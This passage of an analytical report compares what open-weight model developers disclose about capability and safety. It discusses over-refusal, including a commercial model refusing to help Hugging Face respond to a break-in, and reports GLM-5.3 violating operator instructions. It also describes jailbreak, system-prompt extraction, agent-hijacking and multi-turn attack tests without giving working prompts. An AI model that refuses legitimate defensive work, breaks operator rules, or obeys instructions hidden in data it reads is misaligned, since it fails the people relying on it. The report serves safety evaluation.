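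Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points on about 500 tasks. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be low for every model, so harness and budget may explain most of the gap. The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative. VentureBeat writes that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 across the tests it lists, including this one, but in CAISI's runs GPT-5 scored 63.0, about 7 points more than Kimi K2 Thinking. This is evidence against VentureBeat's statement, at least for this test in CAISI's harness. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored only 1.4 points above DeepSeek V3.1 in CAISI's runs.

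### Long-task claims that remain untested

Developers' broadest claims about agents are about how many steps a model can sustain. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K2 Thinking's tool use stays stable over 200 to 300 calls in a row (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). METR's and CAISI's tasks require many calls, but neither organisation has published success rates by number of calls. A tester could measure these rates by giving the model otherwise similar tasks that need 50, 100, 200 and 300 calls.

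Moonshot AI claims that Kimi K3 can sustain long engineering sessions with minimal human oversight. Moonshot itself ran the two tests closest to this claim, FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon. For SWE-Marathon, it used an adapted version with speed requirements recalibrated for a different chip, so its score of 42.0 isn't comparable with scores on the final version.

GLM-5.3 has one outside result on very long tasks, a ranking against other models from Proximal's FrontierSWE run. The ranking doesn't measure how often GLM-5.3 finishes a day's work without help. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so there is no outside estimate of how long a task any of them can complete reliably.

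## What developers report about safety

Anyone who deploys an open-weight model needs to know how it handles harmful requests, because an agent that can repair a server can often break into one too. Developers make four kinds of statement about safety: warnings, descriptions of safety training, measurements of the model's behaviour, and assessments of dangerous capability.

### Warnings, training, behaviour and capability

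The table gives an invented example of each kind of statement and what a reader could conclude from it. The examples concern a model that a stranger has asked to break into a hospital's booking system.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "The model may produce harmful output. Add guardrails before use." | The publisher expects users to deal with the risk |
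| Safety training | "We trained the model to refuse to help with cybercrime." | The developer tried to prevent such help |
| Measured behaviour | "The model refused 95 of 100 requests for help with cybercrime." | The model will probably refuse requests like those in the test |
| Dangerous capability | "The model can't complete an attack on a well-defended network." | Even if the model complies, it won't be much help |

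NVIDIA's card for Kimi K3 has a typical warning that makes users responsible for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms" before deployment but doesn't describe anything harmful that K3 does. NVIDIA also warns that "the image generated" won't blur the people in an input image, although the card lists text as K3's only output. NVIDIA probably reuses this wording for many models.

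OpenAI warns that the reasoning gpt-oss produces before its answers may break OpenAI's content rules. The company chose not to train the reasoning to look acceptable, because that can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. It advises developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users.

A developer's description of its safety training doesn't show whether the training worked. OpenAI used a filter it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous biological knowledge from gpt-oss's pretraining data. It then used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which filtering pretraining data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also one in which a filter was ineffective on gpt-oss.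 It adds that developers often leave out how much data they filtered, which makes these differing results hard to explain.

Measurements of behaviour have to cover both helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It refuses 9.5 harmful requests and 49.5 harmless ones, so 84% of its refusals are mistakes. A developer who reports only the 95% figure leaves out over-refusal, which is most of what users will notice.

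A capability assessment measures what a model could do if it complied with harmful requests. This is especially important for open-weight models, since people can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. An assessment also needs a threshold, a level of skill at which the developer would consider the risk serious. Without one, a score on a hacking benchmark is only part of an assessment. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b as released was below its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also tested versions it had deliberately retrained for harm.

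### OpenAI's measurements of gpt-oss

OpenAI (2025) published more behavioural results than is usual for an open-weight release. It compared both sizes of gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed reasoning model, and, on some tests, with GPT-4o, an older chat model.

The first tests consist of requests that OpenAI's policies forbid a model to fulfil. Another language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that aren't unsafe. On OpenAI's older set of requests, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in every category. OpenAI plans to retire this set because its recent models all score near the top. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, has longer conversations that are closer to real use. The table starts with the category in which gpt-oss-120b scored lowest:

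| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.573 |
| Violent crime | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.633 |
| Harassment or threats | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.695 | 0.745 |
| Personal data | 0.888 | 0.921 | 0.847 | 0.860 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.895 | 0.901 | 0.832 | 0.882 |
| Threatening hate | 0.898 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.867 |
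| Instructions for self-harm | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.735 |
| Illicit sexual content | 0.919 | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.927 |
| Extremism | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.919 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.849 |
| Sexual content about minors | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.939 |

These scores depend heavily on the test. On non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b scored a perfect 1.000 on the older set but 0.692 on the newer one, which uses harder conversations. About three in ten of its answers on the newer set were unsafe by OpenAI's own standard.

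OpenAI says both gpt-oss models tend to do significantly better than o4-mini on the newer set. This is fair for the larger model, which scored higher in nine of the eleven categories and tied in one. It scored 2.8 points lower than o4-mini on violent crime, but OpenAI mentions only the smaller model's lower score there. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, so readers can't tell whether the 2.8-point gap is due to chance. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points. With 2,000, it would be 1.2 points, and the gap would probably be real.

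The scores also don't penalise over-refusal, so a model that refused every request would score 1.000 in all eleven categories. OpenAI's safety section includes no test of how often gpt-oss refuses harmless requests.

#### Jailbreaks and conflicting instructions

OpenAI tested jailbreaks with StrongReject, which wraps a forbidden request in a prompt known to get past refusals in some models. The larger gpt-oss model scored 0.979 to 0.993 across the four categories, the smaller one 0.960 to 0.982, and o4-mini 0.974 to 0.991.

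On requests about non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.979 with a jailbreak and 0.692 on Production Benchmarks, which used no jailbreak. Jailbreaks don't make a model safer, so the difference must come from the requests. OpenAI inserted the jailbreaks into requests from an earlier refusal test, apparently the older and easier set. The results show that gpt-oss resists known jailbreaks on simple requests, but they are weak evidence about long conversations or later jailbreaks.

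The gpt-oss models did worse when instructions conflicted. OpenAI trained them to prioritize the system message, which a host can write, over the developer's message, and the developer's message over the user's. For example, a host might forbid the model to reveal a password, and a user might try to trick the model into revealing it.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
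| Keep the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Resist hijacking by the user's message | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Withhold a phrase, system message | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Protect a password, system message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Withhold a phrase, developer message | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Protect a password, developer message | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

In the hijacking test, the user tries to make the model write "access granted", which the system message allows only under a secret condition. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, failed 22% of the time, and o4-mini failed 8% of the time. gpt-oss-120b also revealed its system prompt in 17% of attempts, compared with under 1% for o4-mini.

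OpenAI acknowledges that the system message is a weaker defence in gpt-oss than in o4-mini, and it doesn't know why. This is probably the most useful safety result in the document for a company that builds on gpt-oss, because many companies rely on the system message to restrict a chatbot. OpenAI points out that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss against the jailbreaks they encounter.

#### Bias and false answers

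OpenAI tested for bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In an ambiguous question, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, the text might say that a grandfather and his grandson were in a phone shop, followed by the question of which one couldn't use a phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A disambiguated question adds the missing fact. On ambiguous questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.87, gpt-oss-20b 0.79 and o4-mini 0.82. On disambiguated questions, they scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95 respectively.

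OpenAI describes these results as about parity, but on disambiguated questions gpt-oss-120b made twice as many errors as o4-mini (10% against 5%). Accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors follow a stereotype. A model that guessed at random between the grandfather and the grandson would be inaccurate without being biased against old people.

OpenAI also tested how often the models answer factual questions wrongly without internet access. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b was right 16.8% of the time and wrong 78.2%, so it declined to answer only about 5%. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, it was wrong 49.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes the errors mainly to the models' smaller size and says that web search tends to reduce them.

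### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

The other main developers published much less about safety in their cards:

| Document | Warning | Safety training | Measured behaviour | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss card | Specific | Data filter and refusal training | Refusals, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, bias, false answers | Assessment against thresholds |
| GLM-5.3 card | None | None | None | Cyber scores, no threshold |
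| Kimi K3 card | None | None | Competitors' refusals on one test | None |
| NVIDIA's card for Kimi K3 | General | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4 documentation | None | Removal of personal data | None | None |

These entries cover only the documents in the first column. Moonshot and DeepSeek also published technical reports, which may contain safety results that those documents leave out. The report that Z.ai cites for GLM-5.3 describes an earlier model, so it can't provide safety results for this one.

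#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 advertises the unexpectedly fast growth of the model's cyber capability. Its ExploitBench score was 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, and the number of ExploitGym tasks completed within two hours rose from 29 to 105. The card includes no refusal, jailbreak or misuse tests, so it doesn't show whether the model would help a criminal attack software.

The capability scores put an upper limit on how often a model refused, because it can't solve a task that it refuses. GLM-5.3 solved 84.5% of the 1,507 CyberGym tasks, so it refused at most 15.5% of them. But the tasks resemble ordinary security research, so a model could reasonably accept them and still refuse to attack a named company.

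Z.ai's omission is more serious than it would be for a weaker model. If a developer finds that a dangerous skill has grown unexpectedly, downstream users need to know how the model uses it. Z.ai may have run such tests privately. Xataka reports that Z.ai's licence requires a security review from the largest providers, which suggests that the company took the risk seriously.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI comes closest to reporting refusals in a footnote about Kimi Code Bench 2.0, its in-house coding test of 80 tasks. Because some tasks are about cybersecurity and safety, Moonshot lists how often competing models refused, but it gives no count for K3. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and fell back on another model in 13, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, and GPT-5.5 refused three.

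K3 apparently refused none of these tasks, though Moonshot doesn't say so. That would fit the British and American testing agencies' finding, reported in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Refusals can also distort the capability comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8 on the test and K3 scored 72.9. If the score is an average over all 80 tasks and a refusal counts as zero, Sol averaged about 74 (64.8 × 80/70) on the 70 tasks it attempted. Sol may therefore be as good at programming as K3 and have scored lower because it refused 10 tasks. Moonshot deserves credit for disclosing the refusals, but a reader who looks only at the table may mistake K3's willingness to attempt every task for greater skill.

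#### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek published separate technical documentation when it released V4 in April 2026. It covers the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but contains no safety test or risk assessment.

The part of DeepSeek's document closest to safety is about privacy. DeepSeek says that it excludes credit card numbers and other sensitive information from its data sources, and screens for personal information that gets in anyway. It also says that a small part of the question-and-answer data for later training may come from users' input, after encryption and anonymisation. The document does not report a test of whether V4 can be made to reveal personal details about private people, which would help show whether these training safeguards worked.

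### What two surveys found

Chae and colleagues surveyed far more models in less depth. They searched the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 for words from NIST's list of AI risks. They also recorded whether each model had a use policy and a licence.

The study found safety-specific content for 376 models (75.2%), although nearly all the models had a model card. Information security was the most common topic, appearing for 288 models. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks appeared for 256, and harmful bias for 183.

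Among the top 500 models, the more popular ones were no better documented on safety. In a regression, the number of downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related words (R² < 0.01). This doesn't show whether the top 500 are better documented than obscure models.

Keyword counts are a poor measure of substance. The sentence "may generate harmful content" can count as safety information even though it gives no test, failure rate or conditions. Chae and colleagues themselves criticize many cards for this. GLM-5.3 came out after the survey, but its card would probably have counted under information security because Z.ai advertises the model's hacking skills. Keyword counts can also miss good documentation. For example, a search of the gpt-oss page on Hugging Face could easily overlook the model's safety results, which OpenAI publishes in a document on its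 own website.

Casper and colleagues examined only ten models but asked more specific questions. They looked at what the developers of ten widely downloaded models from 2025 reported about safeguards that still matter after someone has the weights:

| Safeguard | Models whose developers reported it |
|---|---|
| Safety-related curation of training data | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of the model under tampering | 1 of 10 |
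| Training to make the model resist tampering | 0 of 10 |

Tampering means changing the model, for example by fine-tuning it to stop refusing. The one model with tampering tests is presumably gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues chose these safeguards because someone who downloads a model can switch off an external filter, but would have to teach the model how to make a weapon if it had never learned.

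Ten models are too few for precise conclusions about the whole field. If 26% of all developers reported tamper-resistant training, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample also wasn't random, since it consisted of widely downloaded models. Large developers have more staff for safety work than small ones, so the true share may well be lower than the sample suggests.

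The two surveys show how little someone downloading a model can find out about its safety. Someone choosing among the ten models could find tampering test results for at most one of them. The surveys cannot show that a developer did no safety work, because a company may filter its data or test for jailbreaks without disclosing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or because the results were bad.

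The standard safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would also require developers to describe how they tested the model and when its safety declines, such as during role-play, in which a user asks the model to answer as a fictional character, or in conversations that escalate over several turns. This would improve on keywords because an outsider could repeat the test.

### Use policies and licences

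The survey counted 106 of its 500 models (21.2%) as having a use policy. Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's published usage policy for its Qwen models because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would add 96 Qwen models and raise the total to 202 (40.4%).

Leaving Qwen out is reasonable, because people can hardly follow a policy they have no reason to know about. Such a policy is also harder to enforce, since US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to without getting the user's agreement.

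Permissive open-source licences cover 307 of the 500 models (61.4%), including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. The official definition of open source forbids licences that discriminate between fields of use, so a licence that prohibits weapons development, for example, is not open source. Many developers who want a binding ban on certain uses therefore write their own licences. Another 75 models have no explicit licence, so users have no clear permission to do anything with them.

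Google publishes a separate policy for its Gemma models (3.4% of the sample) and refers to it in their cards. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's own licence for some of its earlier models also included a list of restricted uses. V4 has the MIT licence, which has no such list. DeepSeek states in its card for the August version of V4 Pro that this version has the same licence.

The rules for V4 also depend on how people access it. API customers must accept DeepSeek's terms of service. For people who download the weights, DeepSeek's documentation lists only the MIT licence under "Acceptable Use Policy". Someone banned from the API can therefore download and run V4 without breaking any term that DeepSeek attached to the weights.

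Documents about the same model can also disagree. Moonshot releases K3 under the "Kimi K3 License", but NVIDIA lists a "Modified MIT License" for it, along with NVIDIA's own model agreement and trial terms. A company that wants to use K3 commercially should read Moonshot's own licence.

Even a valid use policy is hard to enforce, because the developer usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model. The policy may help a developer act against a company that openly breaks it, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal who runs the model at home.

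### Why developers disclose different amounts

Habit seems to be the strongest influence on what developers report about safety. Chae and colleagues compared the text of model cards and found that those from the same developer tended to be similar. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety-related words, while Qwen's contained few. OpenAI tested gpt-oss much as it tests its closed models and had already introduced Production Benchmarks for one of those, ChatGPT agent, so publishing the gpt-oss results took little extra work.

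Cost is a weaker explanation, at least for refusal tests. At DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro, 1,000 answers of 3,000 tokens each cost about $10. Writing good requests and checking the grades costs more, but far less than training the model. Filtering data can also be fairly cheap. Casper and colleagues cite a method that used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Tests of dangerous capability are expensive because they need specialists. For one biology test, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions to compare the model with experts.

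Some developers handle safety with a separate guard model, which reads the user's request or the main model's answer and flags harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard is one example, and it has its own model card. A developer who expects hosts to use a guard may see less reason to report how the main model behaves alone. But hosts need that information to decide how strict a guard to use, and people who run the model themselves can leave the guard out.

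Developers also have commercial reasons not to publish safety results. A score like gpt-oss-120b's 0.692 on non-violent crime looks bad in a headline, and a developer can avoid that by publishing nothing. Customers may prefer a model that rarely refuses, and Moonshot's footnote is an example of how a competitor's refusals can make a developer's own model look better.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets a training computation threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets one of 10²⁶.

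A common estimate of the computation for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the EU threshold at about 16 trillion tokens and California's at about 160 trillion. NVIDIA's card lists the size of K3's text data as "Undisclosed", so a reader of that card can't do the calculation. Reinforcement learning adds to the total.

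gpt-oss-120b was probably below both thresholds. OpenAI says that the training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Even at full speed throughout, that is 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴. The developer with the fullest safety results here therefore probably published them without these thresholds forcing it to.

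The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They require developers to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations, including adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

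A developer's choice of licence can affect its duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial agreement, even if anyone can download the weights.

A developer can follow the EU rules without publishing any safety results. It must provide technical documentation to regulators who ask for it, but it has to publish only a summary of the training content. The headings in DeepSeek's V4 documentation, such as "Model dependencies" and "Required hardware", closely match those of a form in the EU's code of practice. That form has no field for refusal or jailbreak tests, which may explain why DeepSeek's document doesn't include any such tests.

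California's law took effect in January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. A developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. If the developer's annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million, it must also publish its approach to catastrophic risks, summaries of its risk assessments and how much outsiders were involved in them. Catastrophic risk covers events such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. A developer could therefore comply without measuring bias, over-refusal or how often its model helps with ordinary crime.

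## How the models behave in outside safety tests

Z.ai published no safety results for GLM-5.2, so the evidence on how the model handles harmful requests comes from outside testers. CAISI ran the most detailed tests, using the weights as Z.ai released them.

### How a refusal test works

A refusal test needs a set of harmful requests and a grader, usually another language model, that decides whether each answer is a refusal. Many tests also include jailbreaks, and the tester sends each request with and without them.

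What a safety test measures depends heavily on the requests it uses. A test made of openly criminal requests measures whether a model recognises stated bad intentions. Technical requests with no stated purpose are harder to judge, because a criminal and a security researcher may want the same thing. Anthropic gives this as the reason safeguards are particularly difficult in cybersecurity, where it wants to let defenders scan their own code.

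A model can also agree to a request without being any help. Suppose someone asks four models how to forge a parking permit, and a useful answer would contain ten particular details:

| Model's answer | Complied? | Details included | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | No | 0 of 10 | – |
| Agrees, then writes generalities | Yes | 2 of 10 | Yes |
| Gives full instructions that don't work | Yes | 9 of 10 | No |
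| Gives full instructions that work | Yes | 9 of 10 | Yes |

The compliance rate is 75%, but only the last answer is much use to a forger. Accuracy is the hardest of the three to measure because the grader has to know the right answer, which in biology may take an expert or even a laboratory.

Graders also make mistakes. If p is the true share of harmful answers, a the share of those that the grader misses, and b the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful, then

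measured rate = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If a model's true failure rate is 5%, a grader that misses 5% of failures and wrongly counts 4% of safe responses as failures will produce a measured rate of about 8.6%. Nearly half of the counted failures are then the grader's mistakes. If the true rate is 80%, the measured rate with the same grader is 76.8%. Grading errors are therefore a much more serious problem when failure rates are low.

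Reporting only the best of many jailbreaks can also inflate the success rate. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each work 10% of the time, and a tester tries them all on 30 requests. A typical jailbreak will succeed 3 times, but the best one will probably succeed 6 or 7 times (20–23%) by chance, if their results are independent. Testers can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

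### CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive cyber operations, including planning attacks, sabotage and getting past defences. Each was a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when they were combined with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

CAISI also measured how detailed the answers were, using the share of relevant keywords they contained from a list written for each question. The best jailbreak tended to lower this share, so an attacker who used it would often have got a less useful answer than by asking directly.

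CAISI doesn't mention using separate requests to choose the best jailbreak, so its results may overstate how well that jailbreak works. This would raise GLM-5.2's measured compliance, so it can't explain why compliance was low. The test set is so small that each request changes a model's score by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently as an agent. It never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which require working attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300.

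Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused more than about a quarter of such tasks would very probably have refused at least one of the ten. All ten concern the same program, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail here too. CAISI didn't grade the answers for accuracy, so the result doesn't show that they would help anyone make a weapon.

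The US models in these tests were versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the comparison doesn't cover models from Google, Meta or xAI. CAISI reports no test of harmless requests, so its results don't show how often the models refuse them.

### SaferAI's finding of no refusals

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

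How SaferAI accessed the model is the least likely explanation for why its result differs from CAISI's on the 30 requests. CAISI used the same downloaded weights in both of its tests, and the model refused most of the 30 requests but none of the 10 agent tasks. The Next Web doesn't say whether SaferAI ran the weights or used a hosted service. If SaferAI used Z.ai's service, any filters there would have added refusals, so they can't explain why SaferAI saw none.

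Irregular also ran GLM-5.2 itself, so only the model's own training could have made it refuse. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model worked on offensive tasks in all three test suites, writing exploits and probing targets. Irregular doesn't report refusals, but the model evidently took on a good deal of this work.

That leaves the framing of the request and the type of task. CAISI thinks framing is responsible, and concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyber offence when nobody states a malicious purpose. But its two cyber tests differ in both respects:

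| | Single message | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious purpose stated | Mostly refused | Not tested |
| No malicious purpose stated | Not tested | None refused |

GLM-5.2 may refuse malicious requests because of the stated purpose. It may also refuse more readily in a chat than during a long series of tool calls, perhaps because most refusal training uses short conversations. A tester could separate these explanations by adding a criminal purpose to the ten agent tasks and removing it from the 30 requests.

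SaferAI's tasks probably belong with the agent tasks, because Opus 4.7 refused during a capability benchmark, and such benchmarks seldom mention a criminal plan. If SaferAI counted GLM-5.2's refusals the same way, its cyber result agrees with CAISI's.

The biology results are less clear, because GLM-5.2 seems to have refused some of CAISI's questions, but it refused none of SaferAI's. "Dual-use" covers a wide range of questions, including many that a biologist would ask for legitimate reasons. CAISI chose its questions for being sensitive, so they may have been more alarming than SaferAI's. A proper comparison would require both sets, and CAISI's is private.

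### What refusals cost defenders

A model that refuses no security work is also useful to people who defend computers. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in after a commercial model refused to help. That refusal would have counted as a success for the commercial model's safeguards in CAISI's agent test.

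Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. The episode is a good example of over-refusal, but one case can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from a permissive model. A test would need matched pairs of requests from attackers and defenders, and would report how often each model helps both.

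### Agent hijacking

Refusals protect other people from the user, but the user can also be the target of an attack. In agent hijacking, someone else hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise her email and one message contains an instruction to send her contacts to a stranger, a hijacked agent sends them.

This differs from the hijacking test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, where the attack came from the user's own message.

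CAISI tested hijacking with HijackEval, a private benchmark in which agents work in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. It combined 4 malicious tasks with these 3 places to hide an instruction. For each model and combination, it picked whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on a development set, then measured that attack's success on a separate test set so that a lucky result in the first set wouldn't inflate the score. None of the public attacks succeeded on GLM-5.2.

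Developers can train a model on attacks that are already public, so a perfect result on them is only moderately reassuring. CAISI therefore also ran an automated system that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed models. This evidence is more limited because CAISI used only one malicious task, one hiding place and five runs of the search. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

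Resistance to hijacking is more valuable in an open-weight model than a high refusal rate. Someone who wants to misuse GLM-5.2 can retrain their own copy to stop refusing, but a hijacker can't retrain the victim's copy without access to it, and the victim has no reason to weaken it.

Agents can also break their operator's rules when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating instructions in an evaluation separate from its tests of multistage attacks.

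### Attacks spread over several messages

CAISI's cyber requests were single messages, but a user can keep talking after a refusal. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the technology company Cisco, compares single messages with longer conversations on eight open-weight models. Cisco's researchers sent each model 1,024 harmful prompts, then attacked the same models in longer conversations. One language model played the attacker and another graded the answers.

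| Model | Single message | Several messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two to ten times, but their own figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. The average success rate rose from 13.1% to 64.2%.

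They conclude that the models can't keep up their defences over a long conversation. Part of the increase may simply be because an attacker who sends several messages gets several chances. If each message had an independent 13.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed in 63% of seven-message conversations. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has refused once will often refuse again, but a fair comparison would still give the attacker the same number of separate single-message attempts. A company that deploys a chatbot may not care which explanation is right, because its users can send as many messages as they like.

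The result for Gemma also has more than one possible explanation. Chang and colleagues attribute it to Google's emphasis on safety, but single-message attacks succeeded against Gemma more than twice as often as against gpt-oss-20b. The Gemma model has only a billion parameters, so it may have been unable to follow a long conversation well enough to produce anything harmful. Testing a larger Gemma model would help show which explanation is right.

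Grading errors could matter for the lowest rates in the table. OpenAI's jailbreak test implies failure rates of 1.8% to 4.0% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the category. A grader that wrongly marked 4% of harmless answers as harmful could turn a true rate of 3% into nearly 7%, slightly more than the 6.35% Cisco measured. Such errors can't explain rates of 80% or 90%. Cisco acknowledges that its results may include false positives and false negatives. It also sells security products of the kind the study recommends.

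The success rate of multi-turn attacks depended more on the model than on the type of attack. Across five families of attack, it ranged from 89% to 95% against Mistral Large-2 and from 36% to 43% against gpt-oss-20b. All eight models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the results don't carry over to newer versions. For example, the rate for GLM-4.5-Air isn't an estimate for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3.

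### Newer results

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

The two companies' models behave much more alike when no attack is used. The unmodified GLM-5.3 refused direct requests about as often as Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The article gives success rates of 64% and 92% for two attacks on the unmodified model. GLM-5.3 has evidently learned to recognise harmful requests, but attacks can easily bypass its refusals.

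This result looks worse than CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks. The two models had different post-training and were tested with different attacks, so GLM-5.3 isn't necessarily less robust than its predecessor. Running the same attacks on both sets of weights would show whether it is.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to the models that did better, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. Anyone with enough hardware can do so for GLM-5.3. The claim about Claude is harder to check because Claude is a closed model.

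*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) covers more developers. It scores their models on harmful requests from public benchmarks, with higher scores for safer behaviour. The table gives the overall score and the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:

| Developer | Overall | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 85.7 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 82.4 |
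| xAI | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Google | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 53.6 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4 |

These scores fit CAISI's biology result well. Z.ai is behind Anthropic and OpenAI, the two US companies CAISI used for comparison, and ahead of the other Chinese developers. It is also ahead of Google and Meta, so the scores don't show that US models in general refuse more. The dashboard gives one score per developer, so it can't separate GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3. It can show either worst-case or average scores, and two sets of figures are comparable only if both use the same type.

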